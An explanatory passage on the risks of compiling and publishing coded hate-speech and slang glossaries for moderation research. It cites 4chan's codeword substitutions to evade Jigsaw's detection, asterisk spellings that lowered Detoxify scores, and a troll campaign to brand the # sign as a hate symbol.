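Keeping data from the police is also risky, because some posts may reveal a real plan to kill someone. Project leaders should decide before work starts who will respond to such a post and when they would call the police, and they should tell the insiders what they decided. They can't promise complete protection, because a court can override a private agreement, as happened with the recordings of former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland. Anyone who obtains a classifier trained on the labels also gains some of the insiders' knowledge without seeing the data.

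### What happens when a glossary becomes public

A published glossary helps moderators and lets other people correct its mistakes, but community members can also use it to see which of their codes outsiders have learned, and may then invent new ones. The Forward's *Online Racists Come Up With New Offensive Codewords* describes "Operation Google", in which users of the forum 4chan proposed replacing the n-word with "google" after learning that Google's Jigsaw unit was using AI to detect abuse. Racists also began to call Jews "Skypes" instead of marking their names with triple parentheses.

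The 4chan users were reacting to a detection tool, not a glossary, and their plan doesn't show how many people adopted the new words. Still, a glossary that feeds such a tool gives people the same reason to change their words.

Communities that aren't hostile also adapt. Chance and Chang replaced a letter of the n-word with an asterisk in tweets that had spelled it out. This lowered the "identity attack" score from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, by an average of 30.7%. Black users who reclaim the word can therefore avoid some false alarms by changing its spelling, and a glossary that listed the new spelling might remove that protection.

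Trolls can also plant false entries. The Daily Dot reported on a 4chan campaign to turn the # sign into a white supremacist symbol. Its organiser hoped that Twitter would have to either accept open Nazism or remove the sign. A project that relied on the forum's posts could have listed # as a hate symbol and flagged millions of innocent hashtags. Before adding a term, a team should check that people used it before anyone announced it as a code, and that they use it when they aren't performing for outsiders.

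A project could publish terms that are already widely known and share newer ones only with researchers and moderators who explain why they need them. Before publishing drug slang, it should ask harm-reduction workers what disclosure might do. If people changed their word for a dangerous batch of pills because the old one had appeared on a public list, the workers might miss the next warning.

None of the research described here measures how much a glossary speeds up such changes. To measure this in a hostile community, a team could publish a random half of its new entries, hold back the rest for six months, and compare how quickly members abandon the terms in each half.
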